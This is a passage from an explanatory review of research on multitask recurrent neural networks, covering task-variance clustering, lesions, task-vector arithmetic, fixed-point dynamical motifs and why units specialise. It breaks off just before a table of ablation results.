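Suppose a task has four stimulus directions, and a unit's activity for them is 0, 0, 0.4 and 0. The mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.03. A unit that prefers another direction, with activities of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, has the same variance. This is useful because both units have the same function for different directions. But a unit with the same activity for every direction, such as 0.4, has a variance of zero, however strongly it responds to the task.

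A unit that signals only the rule therefore scores zero in every task and is excluded from the analysis. This omission matters because a control representation requires activity that differs between rules. Task variance can identify only units whose response to stimuli changes from task to task.

Each remaining unit has twenty task variances. The researchers divided these by the unit's largest variance, so that every unit's profile runs from 0 to 1 and weak and strong units can be compared. They then applied k-means clustering, which sorts items into $k$ groups so that each item is close to its group's average. They tried every $k$ from 2 to 30 and kept the one that best separated the groups, measured by how close units were to members of their own group compared with members of the nearest other group.

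The published version reports about 15 groups, and the preprint about 10. The exact number depends on the particular network and on where the algorithm draws its boundaries, so it matters little. Both versions describe the same main groups. Units in one group have high variance in the same subset of tasks, and a single task usually draws on several groups. The network therefore lies between the two extremes, and its units specialise in processes shared by several tasks. The published version also found that such groups don't form in every network, and that whether they form depends most on the choice of the nonlinear function $f$.

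### Silencing a group

A unit's high variance in a task doesn't prove that the task depends on that unit. To test for dependence, the researchers "lesioned" units by setting all their outgoing weights to zero, then measured performance on all twenty tasks.

The clearest case is a group of units with high variance in the three Anti tasks. When these units were silenced, the network failed completely at those tasks but performed the other seventeen essentially as before. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units had only a minor effect.

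The weights in the preprint's example network show how these Anti units work. The rule lines for the Anti tasks excite them and the other rule lines inhibit them, so they respond only when the rule is Anti. Each unit gets its strongest stimulus input from one direction and sends its strongest output to the opposite direction, so a stimulus on the left activates units that push the response to the right. The Anti units also excite one another and strongly inhibit the rest of the network, which would otherwise produce a response towards the stimulus.

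This circuit fits the modulatory account of control fairly well, because the rule switches one pathway on and suppresses another. But an Anti unit is active only when the rule is Anti and the stimulus is in its preferred direction, which Yang and colleagues rightly call strong nonlinear mixed selectivity. An experimenter who recorded these units without seeing the weights could cite them in support of the transmissive account, so at least in this network, single-unit responses aren't enough to determine which account is right.

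Two other groups specialised in decisions, one in modality 1 and the other in modality 2. A further group had high variance in both the ordinary decision tasks and the delayed ones, where the network has to remember the strength of the first stimulus. These tasks plausibly share units because judging a noisy stimulus over time requires keeping a running total of the evidence, which is a form of memory.

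The group also measured variance separately for each stage of the trial and found units that were highly selective during the response but not during the stimulus. These units presumably help produce the movement in many tasks.

### Comparing two tasks unit by unit

The map of all twenty tasks is hard to compare with an experiment, because monkeys in such studies usually do only two or three. For a pair of tasks, the group proposed fractional task variance (FTV):

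$$FTV_i(A,B) = \frac{TV_i(A) - TV_i(B)}{TV_i(A) + TV_i(B)}$$

A unit with a value near +1 responds to stimuli almost only in task $A$, and a unit with a value near −1 responds almost only in task $B$. A value of 0 means that the unit's variance is the same in both tasks.

Suppose the unit with activities of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0 in task $A$ responds half as strongly in task $B$, with activities of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0. Its task variances are 0.03 and 0.0075, so its FTV is 0.0225/0.0375, or 0.6. FTV exaggerates differences in response strength because variance scales with the square of the response. A unit that responds a third as strongly in $B$ as in $A$ has an FTV of 0.8, even though it takes part in both tasks.

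Twenty tasks make 190 pairs, and each pair has its own distribution of FTV across units. The group described five typical shapes, informally and by eye:

| Relation | Example pair | Distribution of FTV | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Anti and decision 1 | A peak at each end, little between | The tasks use almost separate units |
| Inclusive | Delayed decision 1 and decision 1 | Skewed towards the delayed task | Every unit selective in the simple task is also selective in the delayed one |
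| Mixed | Decision 1 and context decision 1 | One broad hump around 0 | The tasks use overlapping units to varying degrees |
| Disjoint-equal | Context decisions 1 and 2 | A peak at each end and another at 0 | Each task has private units, and both use a third set about equally |
| Disjoint-mixed | Match and non-match to category | Peaks at the ends and a broad middle | Many units are private, and the rest are mixed |

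The shapes were similar across 20 independently trained networks, so they can serve as predictions. Experimenters can test them by recording the same neurons while a monkey does both tasks and computing the same distribution. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* confirmed the disjoint case in its softplus networks, where 74 per cent of units specialised in either Anti or decision 1. Silencing the units assigned to one of these tasks selectively impaired that task. With tanh units, only 30 per cent specialised.

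FTV distributions depend on how the network's activity lines up with individual units, which measures of geometry don't capture. As a check, the published version rotated the activity at random in state space before computing FTV. The rotation preserved the geometry but clearly changed the FTV distributions. Two systems with identical representational geometry could therefore have very different FTV distributions.

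The published version reports that recordings from the frontal eye field of a monkey doing the two context-dependent decision tasks showed a distribution with mostly one broad hump. This resembled networks that learned their tasks one after another more than networks that learned them together.

### A circuit for ignoring the irrelevant stimulus

The researchers used the three peaks for the context decisions to study the circuit behind those decisions. They sorted the units of an example network into group 1, active mainly when modality 1 matters, group 2, active mainly when modality 2 matters, and a shared group.

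Silencing group 1 made the network fail at context decision 1 and left the other tasks intact. Silencing group 2 had the same effect on context decision 2. Silencing the shared group impaired all the decision tasks, including those with only one modality.

The connections explain this pattern. The first stimulus ring projects strongly to group 1 and hardly at all to group 2. Groups 1 and 2 inhibit each other, and each excites itself and the shared group, which contributes most to choosing a direction. The rule input for context decision 2 strongly inhibits group 1, and the input for context decision 1 does the same to group 2.

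On a trial of context decision 1, the rule input silences group 2, so group 2 no longer inhibits group 1. When the two stimuli appear, modality 1 reaches the shared group through group 1, but modality 2 cannot reach it through the silenced group 2. The shared group then settles on the direction that is stronger in modality 1.

The gate doesn't block all evidence from the irrelevant modality, though, because the shared group also gets direct input from both stimulus rings. The network seems to solve the task by strengthening the relevant signal enough to outweigh the irrelevant one.

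This explanation was possible only because the units fell into groups. If every unit took part in both contexts, there would be no group 1 to silence. The published version suggests analysing such networks in state space instead.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

Tasks can share parts by using the same groups of units, or because the difference in activity between two tasks recurs between two others. A network can have either property without the other. If each task used entirely separate units, the network would be clustered but its tasks would have nothing in common. Replacing each unit's activity in a clustered network with a random mixture of the original units' activity would remove the groups but preserve any regular relations between tasks.

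To look for such relations, the group represented each task by a task vector, which is the activity of all 256 units at the end of the stimulus, averaged over all stimulus conditions. The vector keeps only each unit's average activity in the task, which is the part that task variance discards.

Delayed Go is Go with a memory requirement, and delayed Anti is Anti with the same requirement. If the network represents "remember the direction" in one consistent way, the step from one task to the other should be the same in both cases:

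$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{delayed Go}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{Go}} \approx \mathbf{v}_{\text{delayed Anti}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{Anti}}$$

The vectors for the four Go and Anti tasks lay close to the corners of a square, with the Go tasks on one side and the Anti tasks on the other. This arrangement held across 20 networks. The step from context decision 1 to context decision 2 was likewise nearly parallel to the step between their delayed versions. The parallelism score compares steps in much the same way, but between stimulus conditions instead of tasks.

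Training did not explicitly specify these relations. The rule inputs are one-hot, so the rule input for delayed Go is no more similar to the one for Go than to that of any other task. The network could have learned the relations only from the stimuli and the correct responses.

The group then tested whether this arithmetic also works as an instruction. Rearranging the equation gives delayed Anti = Anti + delayed Go − Go, so the researchers set the Anti and delayed Go lines to +1, the Go line to −1, and left the delayed Anti line at 0. The network performed delayed Anti well. It failed with Anti alone and with Anti + delayed Go. By the same arithmetic, Anti + delayed Go amounts to delayed Anti plus an unwanted Go, which is why Go has to be subtracted. Similarly, the network could perform context delayed decision 1 when instructed with context delayed decision 2 + context decision 1 − context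 decision 2.

The weights from the rule lines largely explain this success. According to the preprint, the weight vectors of the different lines are related to each other in the same way as the task vectors, so the composite gives the units nearly the same input as the proper rule line would.

The network had already practised delayed Anti during training, with its own rule line, so only the instruction was new. The Simons Foundation article comes close to misdescribing this as a network doing a new task from a combination of old instructions.

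The arithmetic doesn't always work. Match to category + non-match to sample − non-match to category should instruct the network to do match to sample, but the network couldn't do the task with this input. The published version accordingly does not claim that its network can combine parts of tasks freely. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) may help explain the failure. In networks trained on 15 similar tasks, it found that match to sample and non-match to sample each had a pattern of variance unlike that of any other task, while the two category tasks shared their units. If the network gets from match to non-match in one way for categories and in another for exact directions, a change learned from one pair of tasks won't work for the other.

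### Learning a related task

A fairer test of reuse is to leave a task out of training and then measure how quickly the network learns it. For the published version, the group trained 20 smaller networks of 128 units on Go, delayed Go and Anti, and another 20 on the two context decisions and context delayed decision 2. All reached at least 97 per cent accuracy. The group then trained each network on delayed Anti or context delayed decision 1, which were not in either training set.

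Networks learned the new task, delayed Anti, substantially faster if they had practised tasks with similar components. They could even learn it when the researchers froze everything except the weights from the rule lines. Only one rule line is on, so training had to set just 128 weights. The 16,384 recurrent weights stayed the same, which means the network already had everything else it needed for delayed Anti.

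Networks trained only on the context decisions could also learn delayed Anti through their rule weights alone, though slowly. Their training had never required looking away from a stimulus, so there was no reason to expect a group of Anti units. A preliminary analysis found that they instead used units whose preferred stimulus and response directions happened to differ. So learning a task through rule weights doesn't show that a network has a dedicated component for it, since the network may be using units that serve another purpose.

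### Groups without a circuit

The most serious challenge to the clustering result comes from *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints* (Khona, Chandra and colleagues, 2022), in which the researchers removed every connection between the recurrent units and let each unit feed back only on itself. The network still learned all twenty tasks. It learned faster than a fully connected network and reached the same final performance.

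The pool manages this by holding inputs and adding them up. If a unit's activity is $h_t$, its input $b_t$ and its connection to itself $w$, then, leaving aside the nonlinear function,

$$h_{t+1} = w\,h_t + b_t.$$

A unit with $w$ near 0 loses its past activity at once, while a unit with $w$ near 1 keeps it and adds each new input. After training, the units had split into these two types. Removing those with $w$ near 0 did not reduce performance, but removing the others reduced it to chance on every task except reaction-time Go and reaction-time Anti, which need no memory.

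When Khona and colleagues computed task variance in this pool, they found 12 neat clusters. No unit in the pool affects any other, so the clusters can't be circuits. The weights from the rule lines were similar for tasks of the same family, and units that get similar inputs have similar task variances. A cluster in a task-variance map may therefore show only that its units get similar inputs.

Parts of the 2019 study still hold. Its lesions show that particular tasks depend on particular groups, however the units are connected, and its account of the context decisions rests on the weights between groups, which include strong mutual inhibition. But the pool shows that the twenty tasks don't require such a circuit. Inferring that the units in a cluster work together therefore requires examining their connections as well.

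Khona and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which require a network to hold information but not to transform it over time. Their harder battery, Mod-Cog, adds two requirements. In some tasks the correct direction shifts by an amount that depends on the length of the delay, and in others the response has to drift steadily around the ring. The battery has 84 tasks, or 132 with the combinations. Pools of isolated units never got above 50 per cent on them, even with about six times as many units as the original tasks required. *Growing Brains* (2023) and *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) both use versions of this battery.

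Even if a cluster belongs to a circuit, its task variance doesn't show what it computes. Units that pass on the stimulus, store it or prepare the response all vary with the stimulus direction, and averaging over the trial can make them look alike. Driscoll and colleagues therefore computed the variance separately for each period of each task. In the response period, this separated units used for immediate reactions from units used for responses from memory, and silencing one group impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. This narrowed down when a group matters, but to learn how it turns a remembered direction into a movement, they had to study how the network's activity changes over time.

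## What do tasks share when one network performs them all?

Driscoll and colleagues studied a multitask network's dynamics, or how its activity moves through state space. They found that tasks with a common requirement, such as keeping a direction in memory, reused the same dynamical pattern, which they call a dynamical motif. Most of their evidence comes from locating the network's fixed points.

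### Fixed points

As long as the inputs $\mathbf{u}$ stay constant, the same function gives the next activity from the current one: $\mathbf{r}_{t+1} = F(\mathbf{r}_t, \mathbf{u})$. A fixed point is an activity pattern that this step leaves unchanged,

$$\mathbf{r}^* = F(\mathbf{r}^*, \mathbf{u}).$$

A small deviation $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ from a fixed point changes approximately as $\boldsymbol{\delta}_{t+1} = J\boldsymbol{\delta}_t$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at that point. Each step multiplies a deviation along an eigenvector of $J$ by the corresponding eigenvalue. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, the deviation shrinks to about an eighth of its size in 20 steps. With 1.1, it grows almost sevenfold, and with 1 it stays the same. A fixed point is stable if deviations shrink in every direction, and unstable if they grow in at least one.

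For example, a single tanh unit that excites itself with a weight of 2 and receives a constant input $u$ has fixed points where $r = \tanh(2r + u)$. With no input, it has stable fixed points at −0.96 and 0.96 and an unstable one at 0. Activity that starts on either side of 0 settles at the stable point on the same side. The unit can therefore store which of two categories a stimulus belonged to, with the unstable point as the decision boundary.

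As $u$ increases in steps of 0.05, the lower stable point moves gradually, reaching −0.80 at $u = 0.50$. At $u = 0.55$ it no longer exists, and activity that was resting there moves to the only remaining fixed point, at 0.99. A qualitative change like this is called a bifurcation.

Two stable points can store a category but not an exact direction. A ring attractor can store an exact direction because it is a continuous ring of fixed points, one for each direction. Deviations off the ring shrink, while deviations along it neither shrink nor grow, so the activity stays where the stimulus put it on the ring. Rings in trained networks are only approximate, so Driscoll and colleagues also treat a point as fixed if the activity there drifts slowly compared with the length of the task.

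The network must also hold a direction in memory without responding to it too early. Its outputs are weighted sums of the hidden activity, so the activity can change along some directions in state space, called output-null, without changing any output. Directions that do change an output are called output-potent. In a network with 256 units and three outputs, at least 253 of the 256 independent directions are output-null.

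### From memory to movement

Driscoll and colleagues first trained a network on one task, MemoryPro, which Yang and colleagues called delayed Go. Before the stimulus, the network's activity settles at a fixed point in the centre of a ring of other fixed points. The stimulus changes the input, which changes the fixed points, so the activity moves from the centre toward a point that depends on the stimulus direction. It moves along output-null directions, so the network doesn't respond yet.

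When the stimulus disappears, the inputs and the fixed points return to what they were before it appeared. But the activity now starts away from the centre and moves onto the ring at the point corresponding to the stimulus direction. When the fixation signal ends, the activity is on a ring that extends into output-potent directions, and the network responds.

The memory ring and the response ring could be two separate structures. To find out, the researchers mixed the two periods' inputs,

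$$\mathbf{u}(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{memory}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{response}},$$

raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and located the fixed points at each step. There was a ring at every step, and it turned smoothly from the output-null directions into the output-potent ones. They concluded that it was one ring, which the go signal rotates.

They then trained a network on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, which requires a response in the direction opposite the stimulus, and interpolated between the two rule inputs in the same way. At every step of the interpolation, the network had two stable fixed points during the stimulus, with an unstable one between them. The rule input shifts the unstable point, so the same stimulus sends the activity to one stable point under MemoryPro and to the other under MemoryAnti. After that, both tasks use the same ring, where position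 represents the response direction. The network therefore works out the opposite direction while the stimulus is still on, and it stores the response direction rather than the stimulus direction.

### Fifteen tasks in one network

The main study used 15 of the original 20 tasks. It replaced each ring of 32 stimulus lines with two numbers, $A\sin\theta$ and $A\cos\theta$, which made the dynamics easier to visualise. Two numbers can't represent two stimuli in the same modality at once, which ruled out the other five tasks.

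They also made the inputs noisier and varied the length of each period widely, so the network couldn't predict when a period would end. They report that the changes in timing simplified the fixed points. Attractors may therefore be common in these networks partly because of the training conditions. A monkey that has learned when to expect the go signal has less need for a memory that can last indefinitely.

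The blocks in the variance map, where groups of units serve groups of similar task periods, appeared across 48 combinations of design choices, with three networks for each. Trained networks resembled one another more than they resembled untrained ones, so the blocks came from learning, not just from the inputs. Networks with tanh units grouped task periods similarly, but their motifs did not line up with individual units.

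Tasks begin to share dynamics before the stimulus appears, when the rule input moves the network's activity to a particular region of state space. Activity for tasks with similar requirements starts in nearby regions, and the same stimulus then moves it in similar directions.

The two category tasks are the clearest example. A category here is one half of the circle, so the match and non-match versions need the same decision boundary. As the researchers interpolated between the two rules, the relevant unstable fixed point moved smoothly and stayed unstable. Activity moved away from it roughly at right angles to the boundary. During the memory period, the network used the same two stable points for both tasks. These points stored which half of the circle the direction was in, but not the exact direction, much as the single unit above stores a category.

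DelayAnti (respond away from the stimulus at the go signal) and ReactPro (respond towards it at once) have much less in common. Their activity started far apart and moved through mostly separate subspaces. During the interpolation, the relevant fixed point jumped to a new location, and its largest eigenvalue crossed 1, the threshold for stability.

The two tasks are easy to contrast because they differ in both direction and timing. Across all pairs of tasks, the starting distances and the angles between trajectories formed a continuum rather than two groups, so pairs of tasks vary by degree in how much they share.

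Driscoll and colleagues warn that a jump does not prove that two tasks use different motifs, because another path between the inputs might be smooth. With the single unit, for example, we can make the input slightly negative, weaken the self-excitation from 2 to 0.5, raise the input to 1, and then restore the self-excitation. Along this path, the stable point slides from the lower position to the upper one without a jump. In a larger network, an extra constant input can have a similar effect by moving units to a flatter part of $f$.

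The same example weakens the evidence from smooth paths. If an indirect route can connect two fixed points that look separate, then a fixed point counts as "shared" only relative to a chosen route. A straight line between two rule inputs is a natural choice, but the network never receives the intermediate inputs in training or in use.

### Silencing and reusing motifs

Lesions provide evidence that doesn't depend on interpolation. The researchers silenced groups of units and located the fixed points again. Silencing the group for delayed responses hardly changed the fixed points during the stimulus, but it stopped the ring from rotating into the output-potent directions at the go signal. The network could still process the stimulus but could no longer turn its memory into a response. Silencing the group for Anti stimuli left the dynamics of MemoryPro almost unchanged.

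Removing one cluster damages a specific part of the dynamics, which partly addresses the concern that a cluster might contain only units with similar inputs. But clusters match motifs only loosely. For category memory and for memory of exact directions, the researchers had to silence two neighbouring clusters together, and they acknowledge that the cut-off between clusters is arbitrary.

If tasks are built from motifs, a network that already has the right ones should learn a new combination quickly. The researchers tested this with MemoryAnti, in networks already trained on the other 14 tasks. Like Yang and colleagues, they trained only the rule input for the new task, and the networks learned it. Networks previously trained only on DelayAnti, which supplied the Anti computation, and MemoryPro, which supplied the memory, learned MemoryAnti about as fast and as well.

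Networks that had practised DelayPro and MemoryPro learned slowly and with variable success, because neither task requires an opposite response. One such network developed a new fixed point for the stimulus period but still reused its old memory ring. Training only the rule input worked less well than training a whole network when the held-out task was match to sample or non-match to sample, each of which has its own motif.

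A rule input can only push on the activity, whereas the brain can also change the strength of its connections through chemicals such as dopamine. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, gave a network a similar ability. They wrote its recurrent weights as a sum of simple components,

$$W(t) = \sum_k s_k(t)\,\boldsymbol{\ell}_k \mathbf{r}_k^{\top},$$

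where $\boldsymbol{\ell}_k$ and $\mathbf{r}_k$ are learned vectors. A second, smaller network receives the rule and sets the strengths $s_k(t)$. The main network had 100 units and no rule input, and the modulating network had 20.

The researchers trained a main network and its modulator on DelayPro, DelayAnti and MemoryPro, then froze the main network and retrained only the modulator on MemoryAnti. For comparison, they retrained the input weights of a network without modulation. The modulated network reached high accuracy more consistently, even though it had fewer weights to adjust. Changing how strongly existing connections act may therefore be a better way to recombine motifs than changing the inputs. But both networks' recurrent weights were restricted to a few components, so the result doesn't show that modulation would outperform the unrestricted networks of Driscoll and colleagues.

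### Why networks share attractors

Networks still shared motifs when Driscoll and colleagues made them nearly ten times as large and removed the noise, which suggests that small networks don't share motifs only because they lack room for separate ones. They suspect that the main reason is the tasks themselves, which consist of recurring subtasks, but they don't rule out a role for gradient descent.

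Turner and Barak (2023), in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, give an explanation based on the course of training. They used very simple tasks, such as holding one of two values or producing an oscillation, and gave each task its own input and output. In one training regime, each trial involved one task, and the other task's output was unconstrained. In another, the network had to keep the other output at zero.

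When the other output was free to take any value, the two tasks nearly always used overlapping attractors, and a linear classifier couldn't distinguish their activity. The attractors separated when the other output had to be zero. The researchers use the term "simplicity bias" for the tendency to form no more attractors than the tasks require.

Two tasks can come to share an attractor because attractors form one at a time during training. At first, the only stable state is zero activity. Training then creates a stable point elsewhere, which reduces the error on one task, and the recurrent connections start to pull the other task's activity towards that point. If the other task can also use it, its error falls, and little pressure remains to create another attractor. With two to six tasks that each needed fixed points, a single unstable direction at zero activity was enough unless the outputs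 had to stay separate, in which case the number of unstable directions grew with the number of tasks.

The bias doesn't hold in every case. When Turner and Barak kept training networks that had separate attractors, but without the need for separation, the attractors stayed separate, even with added noise. A network's training history can therefore determine whether its tasks share dynamics. The explanation also doesn't apply directly to the 15-task networks, which have a rule input and use the same outputs for every task.

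Similar answers don't necessarily lie close together on a shared attractor. In networks that learned six functions of the same stimulus value $v$, such as $v$, $1-v$ and $v^4$, the functions' steepness was a better predictor than their values of how much their positions on a shared line attractor overlapped. The functions $v$ and $1-v$ are equally steep, so they are the same by this measure, even though they give opposite answers at the ends of the range.

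In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) offer a reason why different dynamics tend to form one after another. When a new attractor is about to appear, small weight changes have a very large effect along one direction in state space, and this direction dominates learning. Tasks that benefit from the change improve suddenly, and others can get worse. In a network that had to learn both stable points and a repeating orbit, the error for the stable points dropped sharply around step 8,800, while the error for the orbit rose and stayed high for much longer.

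Networks tend to learn simple attractors because of how they are trained, although the tasks don't strictly require them. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 ordinary networks to add up one of two noisy inputs depending on the context. All of them stored the running total on lines of fixed points. The researchers then trained another network with a penalty whenever its activity could linearly predict that of an ordinary one. It learned the task using oscillating activity, without relying on fixed points for memory. Its dynamics were also very different from those of the ordinary networks under dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activity evolves.

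Some of these alternative networks outperformed ordinary ones under conditions harder than those in training. Qian and Pehlevan note that recordings of neural populations also show memory activity that keeps changing during a delay. If gradient descent strongly favours one solution, finding the same attractor in many networks is weak evidence that the cortex uses it.

Tasks that share neurons can interfere with each other even when their activity occupies nearly perpendicular subspaces. Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026), in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, found this in networks they built mathematically instead of training, with a separate subspace for each task. Strong activity for one task pushed neurons towards the flat part of their response function, which weakened the feedback that sustained the other tasks, so the strongest task took over. With enough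 tasks, none dominated, and the activity fluctuated chaotically.

Slightly strengthening one task's connections was enough to select that task, much like the modulation in Costacurta and colleagues' network. The evidence is solid according to *eLife*'s assessment, but reviewers questioned whether the activity is really chaotic and whether inputs could switch tasks instead. The theory also assumes that the tasks have no parts in common, so it doesn't show whether sharing a motif would reduce the competition.

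### Between the fixed points

Fixed points show where activity settles, but a network may do much of its work before it gets there. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, measure how the representation changes along the way. For an input variable $\kappa$, such as the strength of the motion signal, they calculate

$$G_{\kappa\kappa}(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathbf{r}(t)}{\partial \kappa} \right\rVert^2.$$

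A large value means that a small change in the variable changes the activity a lot at that moment, while a value near zero means that the activity hardly depends on the variable.

A network trained to judge one of two inputs, depending on the context, represented both about equally strongly at first. By the time of the decision, the strength of the irrelevant input's representation had fallen to near zero, while the relevant input's representation had stretched around the decision boundary. The network therefore took in both inputs and gradually discarded the irrelevant one.

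Another network had to remember two directions and report them in order. Its activity lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where two angles specify each point. The torus kept its shape during the delay. At recall, it shrank along whichever angle the network was not about to report, and the readout aligned with the other angle. The ring in MemoryPro rotates into the output directions, but this torus also changes shape, so describing rotation alone would miss part of the computation. Each of these networks learned a single task, so whether tasks share such warping remains an open question.

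Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, studied the same 15 tasks with a method that doesn't require fixed points. It calculates how a tiny disturbance at one moment affects later activity, by multiplying the matrices $J$ for all the steps in between. If disturbances spread through the network in the same way during two tasks, the tasks probably use the same dynamics.

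Before training, the effects of a disturbance died out almost immediately in every task. In the trained network, long-lasting effects made up 35 per cent of the total response in MemoryPro but only 2 per cent in ReactPro, which needs no memory. The similarities between tasks largely agreed with the known motifs. Given one pair of task periods that shared a motif and one that didn't, the method ranked the sharing pair higher 92 per cent of the time. Task variance per period scored 94 per cent on the same test, so the simpler measure is at least as good for finding groups of similar tasks.

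In the two category tasks, disturbances could grow by nearly the same amounts but in substantially different directions. This suggests that the tasks share less than their common fixed points alone would indicate. It doesn't contradict the finding that they share fixed points, since activity can approach the same point in different ways.

Hazelden and Shea-Brown found a larger discrepancy in MemoryPro. They interpolated between memory and response inputs in a network trained on all 15 tasks. They found the familiar ring near the memory input, but only a single stable fixed point at the response input, and the activity collapsed towards it. In the single-task network of Driscoll and colleagues, the ring persisted up to the response input. The response period is short, so the 15-task network may produce its response before the activity reaches the fixed point. Smoothly rotating a ring is therefore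 only one of the ways a trained network can turn a memory into a movement.

All these analyses need the network's equations, which nobody has for the cortex. *JEDI* (2026) tests an alternative that fits a model to activity alone. The model recovered both the central fixed point and the approximate ring from simulated recordings of a multitask network performing MemoryPro.

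## Are single units specialised for tasks, and are cortical neurons?

The clusters that Yang and colleagues analysed formed in networks of softplus units. Networks with other kinds of unit often learn the same tasks without forming clusters, so learning many tasks isn't enough to make single units specialise. Tasks can also be well separated in a network where every unit takes part in every task. A researcher who examines neurons one at a time would miss that separation, which complicates any comparison with the cortex.

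### Clusters depend on the type of unit

For the published version of their study, Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks on the twenty tasks, one for each combination of four functions $f$, two network architectures, two ways of setting the starting weights, four strengths of weight penalty and four strengths of activity penalty. They then grouped the units of each successful network by task variance, as before.

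| Function $f$ | Lowest activity | Highest activity | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$ | just above 0 | no limit | more than five clusters |
| ReLU, $\max(x, 0)$ | 0 | no limit | more than five clusters |
| Tanh | −1 | 1 | two clusters |
| ReTanh, $\max(\tanh x, 0)$ | 0 | 1 | two clusters |

More than 80 per cent of the softplus and ReLU networks had more than five clusters, while about 80 per cent of the tanh and ReTanh networks had two. The method can't return fewer than two clusters, so a result of two may mean that the units don't form distinct groups. The architecture, the starting weights and the penalties had much less effect than the activation function.

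Gating slightly complicates the comparison. None of the ordinary recurrent networks with tanh or ReTanh units learned all twenty tasks, and the networks that did all used gated units, which also learn when to update their activity. But gating probably doesn't explain the missing clusters, because the ordinary tanh networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* learned 11 of the tasks and still had few specialised units.

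ReTanh is the most informative case because its units' activity can't be negative, yet the units rarely formed clusters. Yang and colleagues therefore linked clustering to activity that has no upper limit, which they consider realistic for neurons, but they had no explanation for the effect.

### The same separation on different axes

Suppose a network has two units and performs two tasks. In task A, unit 1 carries a stimulus signal $s$ with variance 1 and unit 2 is silent. In task B, unit 2 carries the signal and unit 1 is silent. Fractional task variance (FTV), which compares a unit's stimulus-related variance in the two tasks, is +1 for unit 1 and −1 for unit 2, so an experimenter would call both units perfectly specialised.

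Now rotate the activity by 45 degrees in state space. The activity of the two units becomes

$$\text{task A: } \left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt 2},\ \tfrac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{task B: } \left(-\tfrac{s}{\sqrt 2},\ \tfrac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

Each unit now has a variance of 0.5 in both tasks, so both have an FTV of 0 and neither looks specialised. But the tasks are exactly as separate as before, because task A moves the activity along the direction $(1, 1)$ and task B moves it along the perpendicular direction $(-1, 1)$. A readout that adds the two units gets the full signal in task A and nothing in task B.

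Silencing unit 1 would now damage both tasks equally, but removing all activity along $(1, 1)$ would abolish task A and leave task B intact. For a rotation by any angle $\theta$, the two FTVs are $\cos 2\theta$ and $-\cos 2\theta$, so they are still about 0.77 and −0.77 after a rotation of 20 degrees.

A network with no specialised units could therefore still be clustered, but along directions that don't line up with single units. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that this is roughly true of tanh networks. For each network, they measured the fraction of unit variances below 15 per cent of the maximum. The fraction was high in networks with non-negative units, where most units were nearly inactive in most task periods, and low in tanh networks. But when they correlated the task periods with one another, the tanh networks had much the same groups of similar periods as the non-negative networks.

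### Why non-negative units tend to specialise

Two activity patterns $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are perpendicular if

$$\sum_i x_i y_i = 0.$$

If a unit's activity can't be negative, no term in this sum can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Each unit must then be silent in at least one of the two patterns. The activity of tanh units can be negative, so positive and negative terms can cancel, as in the rotated example, and perpendicular patterns can share every unit.

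A non-negative network could still use the rotated arrangement by adding constant background activity. If $s$ ranges from 0 to 1, unit 1 falls as low as −0.71 in task B, so it needs a background of 0.71 to stay at or above zero. This background makes the network more active overall without changing how its activity varies with the stimulus. At full signal, the squared activities of the two units add up to 1 in either task in the original arrangement. In the rotated arrangement with the background, they add up to 2.5 in task A and 0.5 in task B, an average of 1.5. With no signal, the total is 0 in the original arrangement and 0.5 in the rotated one.

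Driscoll and colleagues propose that a penalty on activity favours giving each task its own units. Motifs that could interfere with one another need perpendicular subspaces, and when units are non-negative and activity is penalised, the best subspaces line up with the units.

The 256 networks only partly support this explanation. Softplus and ReLU networks tended to form clusters whether the activity penalty was strong, weak or absent, and ReTanh networks tended not to, even though their units' activity can't be negative either. ReTanh units also have an upper limit on their activity, which may matter because a unit near the limit can't carry a large signal alone. This would favour spreading the signal over many units, but the sweep didn't test this.

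### Testing for separation by ablation

Similar groups of task periods don't show that one task can be disrupted without the other. Shreya Saha, Benjamin Bergen and Meenakshi Khosla tested this directly in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They looked for a matrix $Q$ that splits the hidden activity into three blocks, one for each of two tasks and a remainder:

$$Q\mathbf{r} = [\mathbf{z}_A,\ \mathbf{z}_B,\ \mathbf{z}_{\text{rest}}].$$

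They adjusted $Q$ until a linear readout could produce the correct answers to task A from $\mathbf{z}_A$ alone, and those to task B from $\mathbf{z}_B$ alone. They tried three increasingly flexible types of $Q$. A permutation can only sort the units into groups, an orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activity, and a general invertible matrix can also stretch and shear it, within limits.

To test a split, they ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, and converted the result back into unit activity. They then measured accuracy on both tasks. Neuropsychologists speak of a double dissociation when one injury impairs one function and spares another, and a different injury does the reverse. Saha and colleagues scored each split with a double dissociation index,

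$$DDI = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) - \max(\Delta'_A, \Delta'_B),\ 0\big),$$

where $\Delta_A$ is the drop in accuracy on task A when its own block is removed, and $\Delta'_A$ is the drop when the other task's block is removed. If removing its own block costs task A 60 percentage points and task B 50, while the unintended losses are 5 and 10 points, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. It uses the smaller intended loss and the larger unintended one, so a split can't score well by isolating just one of the tasks.

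For Anti and decision 1, which have no computation in common, the results were:

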